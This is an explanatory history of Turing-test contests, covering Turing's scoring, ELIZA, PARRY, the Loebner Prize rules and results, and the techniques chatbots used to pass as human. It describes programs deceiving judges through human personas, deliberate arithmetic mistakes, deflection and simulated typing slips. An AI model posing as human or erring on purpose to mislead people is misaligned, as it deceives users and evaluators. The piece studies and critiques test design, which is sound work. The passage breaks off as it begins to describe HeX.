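# Turing-test contests and the human personas that programs use to fool judges

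## Turing's imitation game and the first programs that passed for people

In a Turing test, a person called the judge (many papers say "interrogator") exchanges typed messages with hidden parties, called witnesses, who may be human or machine, and decides which of them is human. Alan Turing, a British mathematician, had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936. He described the test in 1950, when only a few such computers were running and none could hold a conversation.

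Turing proposed the test as a way to discuss whether machines could think, and other people later ran it. The Loebner Prize, a contest for conversation programs, began in 1991, and since 2023 researchers have tried the test on large language models, programs that learn to write from enormous amounts of text. Many of the more successful programs played a persona, a human character with an age, a background and a manner of writing. Whether any of them "passed" depends a good deal on how the organisers counted the judges' verdicts, and some of the best-known counting rules did not come from Turing.

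### The game of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a party game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in a separate room from the judge (C), who knows them only as X and Y. The judge questions them and at the end says which one is the man. They all communicate by typing, ideally by teleprinter, so that the judge can't identify them by their voices.

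The man wants the judge to guess wrong. If asked about the length of his hair, he might reply that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches. The woman wants to help the judge, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully. She can also tell the judge not to listen to the man, but this doesn't help her because he can say the same about her.

Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the judge would decide wrongly as often as in the game between a man and a woman. He asked this instead of "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss.

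The comparison with the man-woman game is the nearest thing to a scoring rule in Turing's paper. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of the paper, treats the man-woman game as part of the scoring procedure and rejects the view that it was a distraction. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, says the machine does well if it fools the judge no less often than the man does. If judges mix up the man and the woman in 40 games out of 100, the machine needs at least 40 wrong verdicts in 100. If men fool the judge only 15 times, 15 is enough. The passing score therefore depends on how well the men do, and nobody can know it without playing the human game first. Hardly anyone has done so. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) played it for *A Rigorous Turing Test* and found no earlier study that had followed Turing's instructions exactly.

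Turing also did not say how many games to play or how long a game should last, and he was unclear about whom the machine should imitate. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings of witnesses in Turing's text: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. Some commentators have concluded that the machine has to pass as a woman. Copeland thinks this unlikely, since Turing gives the part of B to a man later in the same paper. The later contests asked programs only to pass as a person.

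### One witness and a jury

Turing described an earlier version of the idea in a 1948 report. In this experiment, a weak chess player plays either another weak player or a "paper machine", a chess program that a human operator works through by hand, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing said he had done something like this.

He changed the format again for a January 1952 BBC radio discussion, whose script survives as Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952). In this version, a jury replaces the single judge and questions one witness at a time, with no woman or man beside the machine for comparison. The machine passes if a "considerable proportion" of the jury believes the pretence, though Turing gave no figure. He said the jurors should not be experts on machines.

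According to Proudfoot (2024) in *The Turing Test*, Turing saw that jurors in this version might call every witness a machine, without proper thought, to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled by one. Turing therefore had the jury judge many times and sometimes face a real man, so that a juror who always said "machine" would be wrong about the men. This problem does not arise in the 1950 game because the judge must name one of two witnesses as the human.

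### Two ways of counting

Nearly all later tests use one of two formats. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human or machine. The usual score is the pass rate, the share of conversations in which the judge calls the witness human. In a three-party test, the judge talks to one human and one machine and must pick the human. The score is the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine. Guessing would give the machine a win rate of 50%. Researchers call the two indistinguishable when judges pick the human no more often than they would by guessing.

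A pass rate has no natural midpoint, because a trusting judge may call nearly everyone human and a wary one almost no one. A program's pass rate therefore means little without the pass rate of real people before the same judges.

An invented example shows how much the two scores can differ. Five judges each rate how human a witness seems, from 0 to 10. In one test, each judge meets only the machine and calls it human if the rating is above 5. In the other, each judge meets the machine and a person together and picks whichever seems more human.

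| Judge | Impression of the machine | Impression of the person | Verdict on the machine alone | Choice between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 | human | the person |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | human | the person |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | human | the person |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | human | the machine |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | machine | the person |

The same machine has a pass rate of four out of five, or 80%, and a win rate of one out of five, or 20%, which is well below what guessing would produce. It seems human enough when judged by itself, but less human than an actual person when the two are compared.

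If the same judges were more suspicious and every impression dropped by 4 points, no witness would score above 5, and the pass rate would fall to zero for both the machine and the person. The win rate would stay at 20%, because suspicion that falls equally on both witnesses does not change their order. Real judges are less consistent than this, and having two witnesses to compare probably changes what they ask. But the arithmetic shows why a pass rate can change with the judges' suspicion while the program stays the same, and why Turing wanted real men in front of his jury.

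### The 70% forecast and the 30% rule

Before answering objections in his 1950 paper, Turing wrote that he believed computers would, in about fifty years, play the game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The 70% figure is the paper's most quoted number. He had in mind machines with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, or roughly 125 megabytes.

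Turing's figures of five minutes and 70% belong to a forecast about computing around the year 2000. He called his beliefs conjectures, and he followed this one with another, that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two figures from Turing's criterion, which is the comparison with the man-woman game.

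The 1952 broadcast supports the same reading. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Turing said in the broadcast that it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. If he expected judges to be wrong 30% of the time by 2000, but no real success before 2052, he can hardly have counted 30% as success. He may have grown more pessimistic in the two years between the paper and the broadcast, so this argument is only suggestive.

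Near the end of the 1950 paper, Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment. He had therefore invited the later experiments that gave judges five minutes and counted their errors. However, judges being wrong in 30% of games would show that his prediction was right, but not whether the machine did well by the standard of the man-woman game. Gonçalves goes further and reads the 30% figure as a rhetorical way of picturing a future culture in which talk of thinking machines is ordinary.

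Turing's forecast gradually became a pass mark. A judge who is right at most 70% of the time is wrong at least 30% of the time, which sounds like a threshold. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, already paraphrased Turing as predicting that computers would "pass the Turing test at a reasonably sophisticated level" by 2000, and gave the 70% figure as the level. Andrew (2009), in *AISB Symposium on the Turing Test*, describes an October 2008 contest at the University of Reading where success meant fooling judges at least 30% of the time, and where the organisers announced that the best program had reached 25%. The contest also adopted Turing's five minutes, partly for practical reasons. Shah (2009), who had proposed the format with Kevin Warwick, felt that machines were not yet ready for the twenty minutes or more that the prize's founder wanted. In 2014 organisers applied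 the same rule when they announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed.

A pass mark of 30% is low. In a three-party test, a machine can reach it while the judge still identifies the human in seven games out of ten, compared with five by guessing. The mark is hard to interpret in a two-party test because Turing's forecast was about a game with two witnesses. The machine in the table would easily reach 30% when judges met it alone but would fall short when they met it alongside a person.

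### Mistakes on purpose

The 1950 paper includes a short sample of questions and answers. The judge asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland, and the witness declines, saying that it never could write poetry. The judge then asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for about 30 seconds before answering 105621.

The correct sum is 105721. The witness is wrong by exactly 100, the error a person makes by forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column into the hundreds. Turing does not comment on the error there, and a reader might take it for a misprint. Some pages later, he considers the objection that a judge could unmask a machine by setting it arithmetic, because it would be too accurate. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator" rather than try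 to give the right answers. He adds that a faulty machine would probably give itself away by choosing an unsuitable sort of mistake.

Turing's specimen dialogue already contains two devices that later programs relied on. The slow, wrong sum hides an ability that people lack, and the answer about the sonnet hides an inability through deflection, which means avoiding a question by joking, changing the subject or asking something back. Turing was relaxed about such devices and said in the 1952 broadcast, according to IEEE Spectrum, that the machine was "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like".

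Gonçalves argues that Turing would not have approved of the tricks in later contests. He points to a talk from about 1951 in which Turing said that arranging a machine's experiences so that it grew into a structure fixed in advance would be a gross form of cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside. Turing also wrote in 1950 that a machine that learned from teaching would pick up human fallibility without special coaching. Gonçalves concludes that a program built specially for the test is not a valid player, and that nobody has ever seen a practical Turing test.

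That conclusion seems too strong, because the same 1950 paper describes a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes errors on purpose. Gonçalves is more convincing about what Turing hoped for, a machine that had learned a great deal and could answer whatever the judge asked. Turing's other specimen dialogue, an oral examination of a single witness, supports this reading. The examiner asks why a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day, and whether a spring day or a winter's day would do as well. The examiner then asks what is wrong with a winter's day, since Mr Pickwick, a Dickens character, reminds people of Christmas, and Christmas is a winter's day. The witness has to answer each follow-up in light of the previous ones, so replying "I never could write poetry" would not get it through the second question.

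### ELIZA

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, the first program that many people treated as a conversational partner. It would have quickly failed Turing's test, because it had no knowledge of the world and no representation of what a sentence meant. It formed its replies by manipulating the user's own words.

1. The program scans the typed sentence for keywords from a list and takes the one with the highest rank.
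2. It compares the sentence with patterns that belong to that keyword. One pattern might be "I am", followed by anything.
3. It swaps the pronouns in the part it has matched, so that "my" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you".
4. It puts that part into a ready-made frame, such as "How long have you been …?"

A user who types "I am very unhappy these days" can get the reply "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The program has matched two words and copied the rest. If it finds no keyword, it gives a remark that suits almost anything, such as "Please go on", or returns to something the user said earlier after the word "my". Returning to an earlier remark looks like memory, and even insight, but the program picks the remark without regard to its meaning.

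The rules for these replies were in a separate script, so Weizenbaum could have written scripts for various roles. The famous one imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, whose method relies heavily on reflecting the client's statements back. Weizenbaum chose this role because a psychiatric interview is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one party can act as if they knew almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has some purpose in asking, not that the therapist has never heard of boats.

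Much of the program's success in passing for a person therefore came from its role as a therapist. Its ignorance looked like a therapist's technique, and people expect a therapist to answer questions with questions. The user also supplied all the content, so the program had few chances to say anything false.

Weizenbaum was surprised by how people reacted. He later said that his secretary had watched him build the program for months and knew what it was, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. People's tendency to credit simple programs with human understanding is now called the ELIZA effect.

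The effect is weak evidence that Turing's test is too easy, though it is often cited as proof. Shieber, a computer scientist who served as a referee at the first Loebner contest, writes that since ELIZA it has been known that a test based on fooling people is "confoundingly simple to pass". But ELIZA's early users were not judges. Nobody had asked them to look for a machine, they had no human witness to compare with the program, and some of them, like the secretary, knew that they were typing to a computer. They showed a readiness to confide in a program and to feel that it understood. Judges may bring the same readiness to a test, but the users' reactions don't provide a pass rate. Weizenbaum himself objected to treating ELIZA as a candidate for the test, as Wellyanto and colleagues mention. Decades later, experimenters put ELIZA in front of actual judges as a control.

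### PARRY

PARRY was the first program to face something like a controlled Turing test, with experts as judges. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist then at Stanford University, built it with colleagues as a model of paranoid thinking, and the group published its tests in 1972. PARRY played a patient and had a much fuller persona than ELIZA's therapist: a single man of 28, a post office clerk who bet on horses, had quarrelled with a bookmaker and now believed that the Mafia was after him.

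PARRY kept running values for fear, anger and mistrust, which shaped its replies. Remarks on sore subjects, such as the character's family or appearance, raised these values. High anger made the replies hostile, and high fear made them evasive. When the interviewer avoided sore subjects, the program tried to steer the conversation towards the story of the bookmaker, for which it had the most prepared material.

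PARRY's paranoid persona excused failures that ELIZA's therapist persona could not. A therapist can get away with knowing nothing, but seems odd if they ignore what the patient says or snap at an innocent question, while a paranoid patient can do both. When PARRY didn't understand a question, it could change the subject or ask why the interviewer wanted to know, and either response fit the diagnosis.

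For the test, psychiatrists first interviewed PARRY and real paranoid patients by teletype. Colby's group then mailed transcripts to other psychiatrists, who each had to tell an interview with a patient from one with the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 were wrong. The group suspected that people who knew computers might do better, so it sent the same material to computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right and 35 were wrong. Shieber's summary that the psychiatrists did no better than chance fits these numbers, but with only 41 replies, their true rate of correct answers could be anywhere between a little over a third and about two thirds.

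Scored as a three-party test, PARRY won about 49% of the time against the psychiatrists and 52% against the computer scientists. Taken at face value, these rates mean that the judges could not tell PARRY from a person. They were far above the 30% in Turing's forecast and came 28 years before its date.

PARRY's result should count for much less, for two reasons. First, the psychiatrists who gave the verdicts could not ask questions. They read interviews conducted by other psychiatrists, so they could judge only what those interviewers had brought out. Second, the interviewers asked the questions one asks a patient, and none of them pressed PARRY as Turing's examiner presses his witness about the winter's day.

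The other reason is the choice of humans for comparison. PARRY only had to resemble patients whose own answers were often unresponsive or beside the point, and Shieber reports that critics attributed the chance-level result to this. He uses the term "PARRY's finesse" for the strategy of choosing a character for whom the program's failures are normal behaviour. Weizenbaum replied to the experiment in 1974 with a parody. He announced a model of infantile autism, as psychiatrists then called it, which needed only a typewriter with no computer attached and responded exactly as he said such a patient does, "not at all". The parody was a crude picture of autism, but it identified a flaw in the test's design, since a program that does nothing will reach 50% if the human witness gives the judge nothing to go on.

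## The Loebner Prize: rules, results and the dispute over its purpose, 1991 to 2019

In 1985 Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, suggested to his friend Robert Epstein, a psychologist, that Turing's test should become a yearly contest. Epstein later ran the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts and got Loebner to pledge $100,000 to the first program that passed. Loebner also required the organisers to hold a contest and award a prize every year, so a smaller sum went each time to the program that seemed most human, however far it was from passing. The contests ran from 1991 to 2019, and nobody won the $100,000.

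### Boston, 8 November 1991

A committee that included Weizenbaum and the philosophers Daniel Dennett and W. V. Quine spent almost two years planning the first contest. According to Epstein's account in *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009), the committee rejected Turing's pairing of one machine with one person because it would have been fair only if the human opponents were equally skilled, and it would not have shown which program was best. The committee decided instead that every judge should visit every terminal.

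The committee also believed that no program could survive open questioning, so it added two rules. Judges had to keep to a single topic at each terminal, which the entrants chose for their own programs. Judges also had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". Referees watched the judges and the human witnesses to enforce the rules. The ten judges had answered a newspaper advertisement that asked for little more than the ability to type, and the committee chose people with no special knowledge of computers.

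Some accounts mention ten terminals and others eight. The committee planned ten, six for programs and four for people, but rented equipment failed on the day and two of the human witnesses could not take part. Shieber and Epstein both report that eight terminals ran. Seibel (1992), in *Turing Test, Etc*, reports eighty transcripts, one for each of ten judges at each of eight terminals. The length of the conversations is less certain. Shieber says the organisers cut them from about fifteen minutes to about seven to meet the press's deadlines, while Epstein gives thirteen minutes and Seibel fourteen. The longer times look right, because Shieber's extracts from one judge's conversation with the winning program span more than seven minutes.

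Each judge ranked the eight terminals from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. The ranks decided the prize, and the organisers recorded the line only for information. Under Epstein's rule, a program would pass if its median rank equalled or beat that of one of the human witnesses, so the pass mark depended on how human the less convincing witness seemed.

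The two people came first and second. Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", came third and won $1,500 as the best program. Five of the ten judges mistook it for a person. Two made the same mistake about a program on romantic problems that Kenneth Colby, PARRY's creator, had entered with Peter Colby, and one did so about a program that posed as a seven-year-old girl. In all, the judges mistook a machine for a person in 8 of 60 verdicts.

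The 50% pass rate is well above the 30% that later organisers treated as Turing's pass mark. Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test, until Dennett threatened legal action on the committee's behalf. But there are several reasons to discount the 50% figure.

The scoring instructions may have led some judges into errors. The organisers had told them that people were operating at least two of the terminals, and after the equipment failure the number was exactly two. A judge who mistook one of these people for a machine therefore had to call a program human to follow the instructions. Shieber thought this might explain one or two of the eight errors. Epstein conceded that it could have forced two of them but pointed out that some judges had ignored the instructions.

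The judges were also easy to fool. Seibel reports that the organisers had prospective judges chat with ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, on a laptop that was not connected to anything. Over half said they were talking to a human. PC Therapist did no better with the ten judges than ELIZA had with the candidates, although the conditions were different.

Finally, spectators reached different verdicts from the judges on the same conversations. About 200 people watched on large screens, and only five of the 77 who filled in forms called PC Therapist human. Spectators who claimed expertise in computing ranked the terminals much as the others did, so the judges' ignorance of computers probably does not explain their mistakes. Epstein suggests that the spectators did better because they could talk to one another.

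### A topic with no wrong answers

PC Therapist closely resembled ELIZA but had a much larger stock of replies, and it often repeated a judge's sentence back with the pronouns changed. Its rivals used similar methods, but Weintraub had chosen a better topic.

One of PC Therapist's rivals had dry martinis as its topic. When a judge asked what gin was made of, the program replied that it wasn't sure, and it did no better with the judge's next four messages. A person who offers to talk about martinis should know something about gin, so the judge could count each of these replies as evidence that the program wasn't human. PC Therapist's advertised topic was whimsy, and nobody can say what a person ought to know about that. When a judge asked whether it was repeating things just for laughs, it apologised and blamed a missing electronic organiser, which was silly but consistent with its topic.

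Shieber pointed out that whimsical conversation is a style, not a subject, and that this program's version of it amounted to a series of non sequiturs. Sensible replies counted as evidence of a person and nonsensical ones as whimsy, so the judge's impression could improve during the conversation but had little reason to get worse. Shieber regarded this as another case of PARRY's finesse and thought that Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole. Epstein similarly told Discover (1992) that people accept wise men, poets and the mentally ill as human even when they talk nonsense.

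The ban on trickery also protected the winning program. At the press conference, Shieber asked its author, Weintraub, how he would have unmasked it, and Weintraub could not name a method that the rules permitted. He first suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program later repeated it, but Shieber told him that this broke the rules. He then suggested asking the same question several times, which also broke the rules.

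Typing may also have influenced the judges. The committee let each entrant decide whether replies appeared all at once or letter by letter, with mistakes and corrections. Epstein thought PC Therapist was the only program that imitated human typing well, and that another did it so badly that judges could recognise it as a machine from its typing alone. He and a student found that none of word length, sentence length or standard readability scores predicted the judges' ratings.

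In 1992 the committee favoured programs with clear subjects. Weintraub entered "men vs. women" and won again. He won a third time in the next contest with "liberal or conservative". He evidently did not need whimsy as his stated topic to win, but each of these two contests had only three entrants, so the wins are weak evidence of how good the program was.

### Human witnesses taken for machines

Cynthia Clay, a writer, was one of the two human witnesses in the 1991 contest. Three judges took her for a machine (Seibel says two, but Shieber and Epstein agree on three). At least one reasoned that no human would know as much about Shakespeare as she did.

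Clay's knowledge was probably not the only reason some judges mistook her for a computer. Her replies arrived in bursts, as a computer's output might, and she often quoted long passages word for word. She also gave nearly every judge a different favourite play, to keep herself interested, which confused spectators who saw several of her conversations. Still, the judge who mentioned her knowledge wrongly assumed that no person could know so much. Turing had expected machines to hide their skill at arithmetic because it would give them away, and Clay could have benefited from hiding her knowledge in the same way.

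Rose-Ann San Martino, one of the judges, told Seibel that she could not tell whether Clay, her first conversation partner, was human because she did not yet know how well a program could converse. The bad programs she talked to later were much easier to identify, mainly because they repeated themselves and failed to answer questions.

The third contest had five human witnesses and three programs. Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994) reports that judges mistook two of the people for software, as had happened to Clay. The two had abortion and martial arts as their topics, and one judge ranked Weintraub's program above both of them.

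The contest also came to award the title "most human human" to the person judges found most convincing. This gave the human witnesses an incentive to be convincing. A bored or guarded witness makes the programs look better, and one can't tell from the results whether a program has improved or a person has performed badly. The journalist Charles Platt won the title in 1994 and attributed his success to being moody, irritable and obnoxious.

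The writer Brian Christian served as a human witness in Brighton in 2009 and described the experience in *The Most Human Human*. The organisers advised him to just be himself. He thought this was complacent, since the best program had fooled a quarter of the judges the year before. He prepared by reading old transcripts and decided to say as much as he could in each five-minute conversation, because a witness who gives short, correct answers leaves the judge with little evidence. He won the "Most Human Human" title. His account suggests that an ordinary person who only answers questions politely can be a weak opponent for a program.

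### Shieber's critique

The yearly prize depended only on how a program ranked against the other entries, so a program could win even if every judge knew it was a machine. A programmer with a year to spare could work on language understanding, which might produce nothing usable for a decade, or could add more convincing typing errors and more jokes and perhaps move from third place to first. In 2014, for example, all four judges ranked the program Rose first among the four finalists. Rose received the best possible score, but the ranking did not measure how close it came to seeming human.

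Shieber made this argument with an invented prize for human-powered flight, founded in Leonardo da Vinci's time and awarded every year. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first contest. Nobody can invent the wing in time for the next one, so the other contestants build bigger springs. After twenty-five years, the head of the committee announces that the field has made little progress, although scientists elsewhere have been learning things that will one day make flight possible. After the Boston contest, Epstein had similarly remarked that conversation programs had made little progress in twenty-five years.

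Shieber compared the Loebner Prize with the Kremer Prize, which offered £5,000 in 1959 for a human-powered flight around a half-mile figure of eight. A team won it in 1977. The Kremer Prize had a clear aim, and the basic science already existed, so what remained was good engineering. Shieber thought the Loebner Prize had neither advantage.

The prize's official purpose was to further "the scientific understanding of complex human behavior", but Shieber could not think of a scientific goal that the contest served well. He also thought it was a poor way to teach the public about artificial intelligence, because the headlines about fooled judges were misleading. Dennett had suggested that the contest might reveal something about the psychology of judges, but Shieber replied that nobody had designed it as a controlled experiment.

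He also thought the two restrictions had ruined the test. The referees had tried to define natural conversation as what one might say to a stranger on a plane. By that standard, a judge could ask whether Washington had any zoos but not whether it was bigger than a breadbox. Asking whether Washington had many marmosets sounded like a trick, but asking about marmosets in its zoo did not. Even the topic rule was unclear. One judge asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson", and the referees could not agree on whether this was a question about Shakespeare.

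On more technical grounds, Shieber objected that narrowing the subject does not make the task easier. A program that can talk freely about Washington needs most of the abilities it would need to talk freely about anything, just as a calculator that only multiplied even numbers would be no simpler to build than one that multiplied any numbers. Researchers already tested language programs on limited tasks, such as retrieving facts from a database, where they could measure success without relying on a lay judge's impression. But Shieber thought these tests also tended to reward narrow engineering tricks.

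He proposed abandoning the contest and having a committee of eminent thinkers from several fields award the money for particular discoveries that seemed likely to help with Turing's goal, even if they gave no advantage in a present-day test. Specialists would nominate and vet the work before the committee considered it. The committee would make an award only when something deserved it and, like the Nobel committees, would reward finished work rather than performance on the day.

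### Loebner's reply

Loebner replied in the same issue of the journal, in a piece since reposted as *Why a Loebner Prize*. He wrote that his first purpose had been to develop the Turing test itself, which philosophers had discussed for decades but nobody had run. He took Shieber's title, *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, as proof that running it had taught people something. His claim that nobody had run the test overlooks Colby's experiment with PARRY, but his point about learning from running it is fair. The problems with topic rules, pass marks and human witnesses became much clearer once the committee had to deal with them, and Epstein says that Turing's paper had not specified a result anyone could interpret.

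Loebner's second purpose was to advance artificial intelligence and measure its state. This was why he insisted on a yearly award. He wanted entrants to know that somebody would win, and that they were competing with one another, not with "someone's idea of the perfect program". He thought a primitive winner would encourage others to enter. He also described the prize as a social experiment to see whether one person's small effort could spur a whole field.

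Loebner replied to the story of the springs that an annual contest leaves time for long-term work, because entrants who are not ready can wait. He added that research on springs might have been useful anyway. Mozart had complained about the pain of riding to Vienna in a mail coach, which better suspension would have eased.

The first answer is only half right. Nothing stopped anyone from working for ten years before entering, but the prize offered no money during those years and rewarded tricks throughout. Shieber's worry about diverted effort, however, seems exaggerated. The yearly prize was about $2,000, too little to change what a research laboratory did, and Shieber says that nearly all the entrants were amateurs. The money was enough to motivate some of them. Richard Wallace, whose program ALICE won three times, told Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003) that the annual prize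 had certainly motivated him.

The contest's results were hard to compare from year to year, which weakened Loebner's claim that it would measure progress. After the original committee left, a different institution ran the contest almost every year, usually with a new committee that started from scratch. The judges, the time limits and the number of human witnesses all changed. A program could therefore do better than the previous year's winner either because it was a better program or because its judges were more trusting.

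Dennett and the rest of the committee resigned because Loebner refused to add a preliminary round that Dennett and a colleague had proposed. The round would have been like the compulsory figures in ice skating. Programs would have had to work out what pronouns referred to, or follow arguments with unstated premises, and only those that did well would have gone on to the conversations. Dennett told Salon that a laboratory with a serious language program would not enter a contest that a hobbyist's tricks could win. John Sundman, who wrote the Salon articles, sided with Loebner and saw the proposal as a way to keep amateurs out. It would probably have had that effect, but it would also have penalised programs that merely dodged questions.

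Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of artificial intelligence, objected more bluntly. In 1995 he called the contest an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign" and offered $100 to anyone who got Loebner to revoke the prize. According to Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003), Loebner replied that he would stop only when a program won the top award. Minsky would then owe the winner $100, so Loebner advertised him as a co-sponsor for years.

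### What the rule changes did to entrants

From 1995, judges could raise any subject. Loebner had never liked the old restriction on subjects, which he called a "horrible rule" in *Letters* (Loebner, 2003). Judges could now type gibberish or repeat a question, as Weintraub had suggested in 1991. Entrants could no longer choose a subject and prepare for it. Their programs needed a reply to everything, so general-purpose deflection became more valuable. Weintraub's program won again in 1995.

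Loebner also made the top award harder to win. After the committee resigned, he required a winning program to handle sound and images as well as text, because he believed Turing had intended a broader test than people recognised. In a 2001 message, *Re: Turing Test question*, he recalled that this requirement caused strong protest and that he had lacked the strength to demand robotics too. Nobody won the top award or a separate $25,000 prize for a text-only test.

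The judging format changed several times. A human witness in the 1996 contest wrote in Salon (1997) that five judges each ranked five programs and one person. In later contests, judges compared a program with a person side by side.

| Contests | How judges met the witnesses | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | every terminal in turn, one topic at each | 7 to 14 minutes each, depending on the account |
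| 2003 | one witness at a time | 5 minutes each |
| 2004 to 2007 | a program and a person as a pair | 20 minutes or more per pair |
| 2008 and 2009 | a program and a person at the same time | 5 minutes per pair |
| 2010 to 2018 | a program and a person at the same time | 25 minutes per pair |
| 2019 | programs only, with the public as judges | open sessions over four days |

In his 2003 letter, Loebner asked how his contest differed from the exercise Turing had described, now that the topic rule was gone. One difference was that, under that year's rules, judges still met witnesses one at a time. From 2004, each program was paired with a person and had to seem more human than that person, so a generous judge no longer helped it.

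Longer conversations hurt programs with a limited stock of replies. Repetition and unanswered questions, which gave programs away to San Martino in 1991, take a while to show. In 2008, when the program Elbot won, a judge had about two and a half minutes for each witness. Twenty-five minutes gave judges far more time for follow-up questions.

For many years the contest software also showed judges each character as the witness typed it. Judges could recognise a program that produced perfect text at a steady speed, so entrants had to write code for pauses, slips and corrections. This work had nothing to do with understanding the judge, and Weizenbaum had dismissed it as trivial when the first committee discussed it. The display also let human witnesses react to a judge's sentence before it was finished. In 2017 the organisers switched to whole messages, and entrants no longer needed to imitate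 typing.

Some later contests chose their finalists with set questions. In 2007 these included what a hammer is for and whether a train is faster than a plane, as well as questions about earlier parts of the conversation. This selection process resembles Dennett's preliminary round, except that a program did not have to answer intelligently to qualify. University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* describes how staff and students saw all the programs' answers to each question and voted for the most human-like, so a funny evasion could beat a correct answer even at this stage.

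### The last contest

The AISB, a British society for research on artificial intelligence, took over the prize in 2014 and held it at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked as a codebreaker. The contest got little public exposure there, so the organisers could not secure sponsors. Loebner died in 2016. The 2018 contest was the last to use judges and hidden human witnesses.

In September 2019 the contest moved to Swansea University, as part of a public event that included workshops for over 200 schoolchildren. BBC News' *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* reported beforehand that there would be no judging panel and no human competitors. Seventeen programs took part instead of the usual four finalists, and visitors knew they were talking only to programs. Entrants no longer had to deceive anyone or seem more human than a person, and being entertaining could count for more than pretending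 to be human.

Steve Worswick's program Mitsuku won the award for the most human-like chatbot, its fourth win in a row and fifth in total, according to AISB (2019). It also won a new award for the best chatbot overall, which did not depend on seeming human. The AISB held no contest in 2020.

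## How the contest programs held off their judges

Most programs in the Loebner contests answered judges much as ELIZA had answered its users, but with many more rules. The programmer guessed what judges might type, wrote patterns to recognise it and attached a reply to each pattern. The program did not work out what a sentence meant, so the programmer also had to prepare for messages that fitted no pattern. Programmers put much of their ingenuity into hiding from the judge when no pattern matched.

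### From the judge's message to the reply

Richard Wallace's ALICE is a clear example of the method. It had about 41,000 rules, compared with about 200 in ELIZA, according to Wallace's *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.* Each rule pairs a pattern with a reply. The pattern is a string of words that may include an asterisk, which stands for any word or words.

Suppose a judge sends three messages to a small program that has only a few of the rules Wallace gives as examples.

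1. The judge asks, "Do you know who Socrates is?" The program ignores capitals and punctuation and compares the message with its patterns word by word from the left, trying exact words before the asterisk. The message fits "do you know who * is", with "Socrates" in place of the asterisk.
2. This rule contains no answer. It makes the program start again with a simpler question, "who is Socrates", which matches another pattern exactly and produces a stored description. The author can therefore write one entry on Socrates and let general rules deal with the many ways of asking for it.
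3. The judge writes, "I need help with my essay on him." This fits "I need help *", and the program replies, "Can you ask for help in the form of a question?" It would give the same reply to someone who needed help with a marriage.
4. The judge asks, "Did Plato invent half of what he said?" No specific pattern fits, so the program falls back on a rule whose pattern is a single asterisk. It picks a line at random from a list and asks, "What's your favorite movie?"

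Only the first reply related to Socrates, though a generous judge might think the second came from someone fussy and the third from someone bored with philosophy.

ALICE could also take its own last sentence into account. If it had asked "Do you like movies?" and the judge typed "yes", it could ask for the judge's favourite. Wallace thought that casual conversation rarely needed more memory than this, because people mostly respond to the latest remark.

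He regarded data as his real advance over ELIZA. ALICE was on the web, and its software saved messages that had matched only a pattern with an asterisk. He and other volunteers could then write specific replies to the most frequent ones. This worked because people say much the same things to a program. About 2,000 words accounted for 95% of the first words users typed, and each was followed by just under two different second words on average.

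Wallace found that the messages roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common item occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If a million different messages followed this law exactly, replies to the 10,000 most common would cover about 68% of what people typed, and replies to the next 10,000 would add only about 5 percentage points. An author can therefore cover most small talk quite quickly, but will always miss some unusual questions, the kind a judge who wants to expose a program will ask.

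Authors also had to decide how loosely a pattern should fit. A looser pattern catches more rewordings, but also more sentences its author never had in mind. Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University used loose patterns in Julia, which he entered in the early contests. *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (Foner, 1993) includes code that Julia shared with a simpler program. One pattern matches "are", "you" and "robot" in that order with anything in between, and it and 23 similar patterns lead to the same group of evasive replies. When Foner offered Julia a cookie, it accepted. It also accepted cake with glass shards, evidently because its pattern ignored everything after "cake".

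### HeX and programs that reused text

Jason Hutchens, then at the University of Western Australia, wrote HeX in a month to show how little the contest demanded. A lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, *The problem with the Loebner Prize*, records that he programmed the 1996 winner. According to his 1996 essay, *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, HeX took the judge's message one sentence at a time and tried several methods in order.

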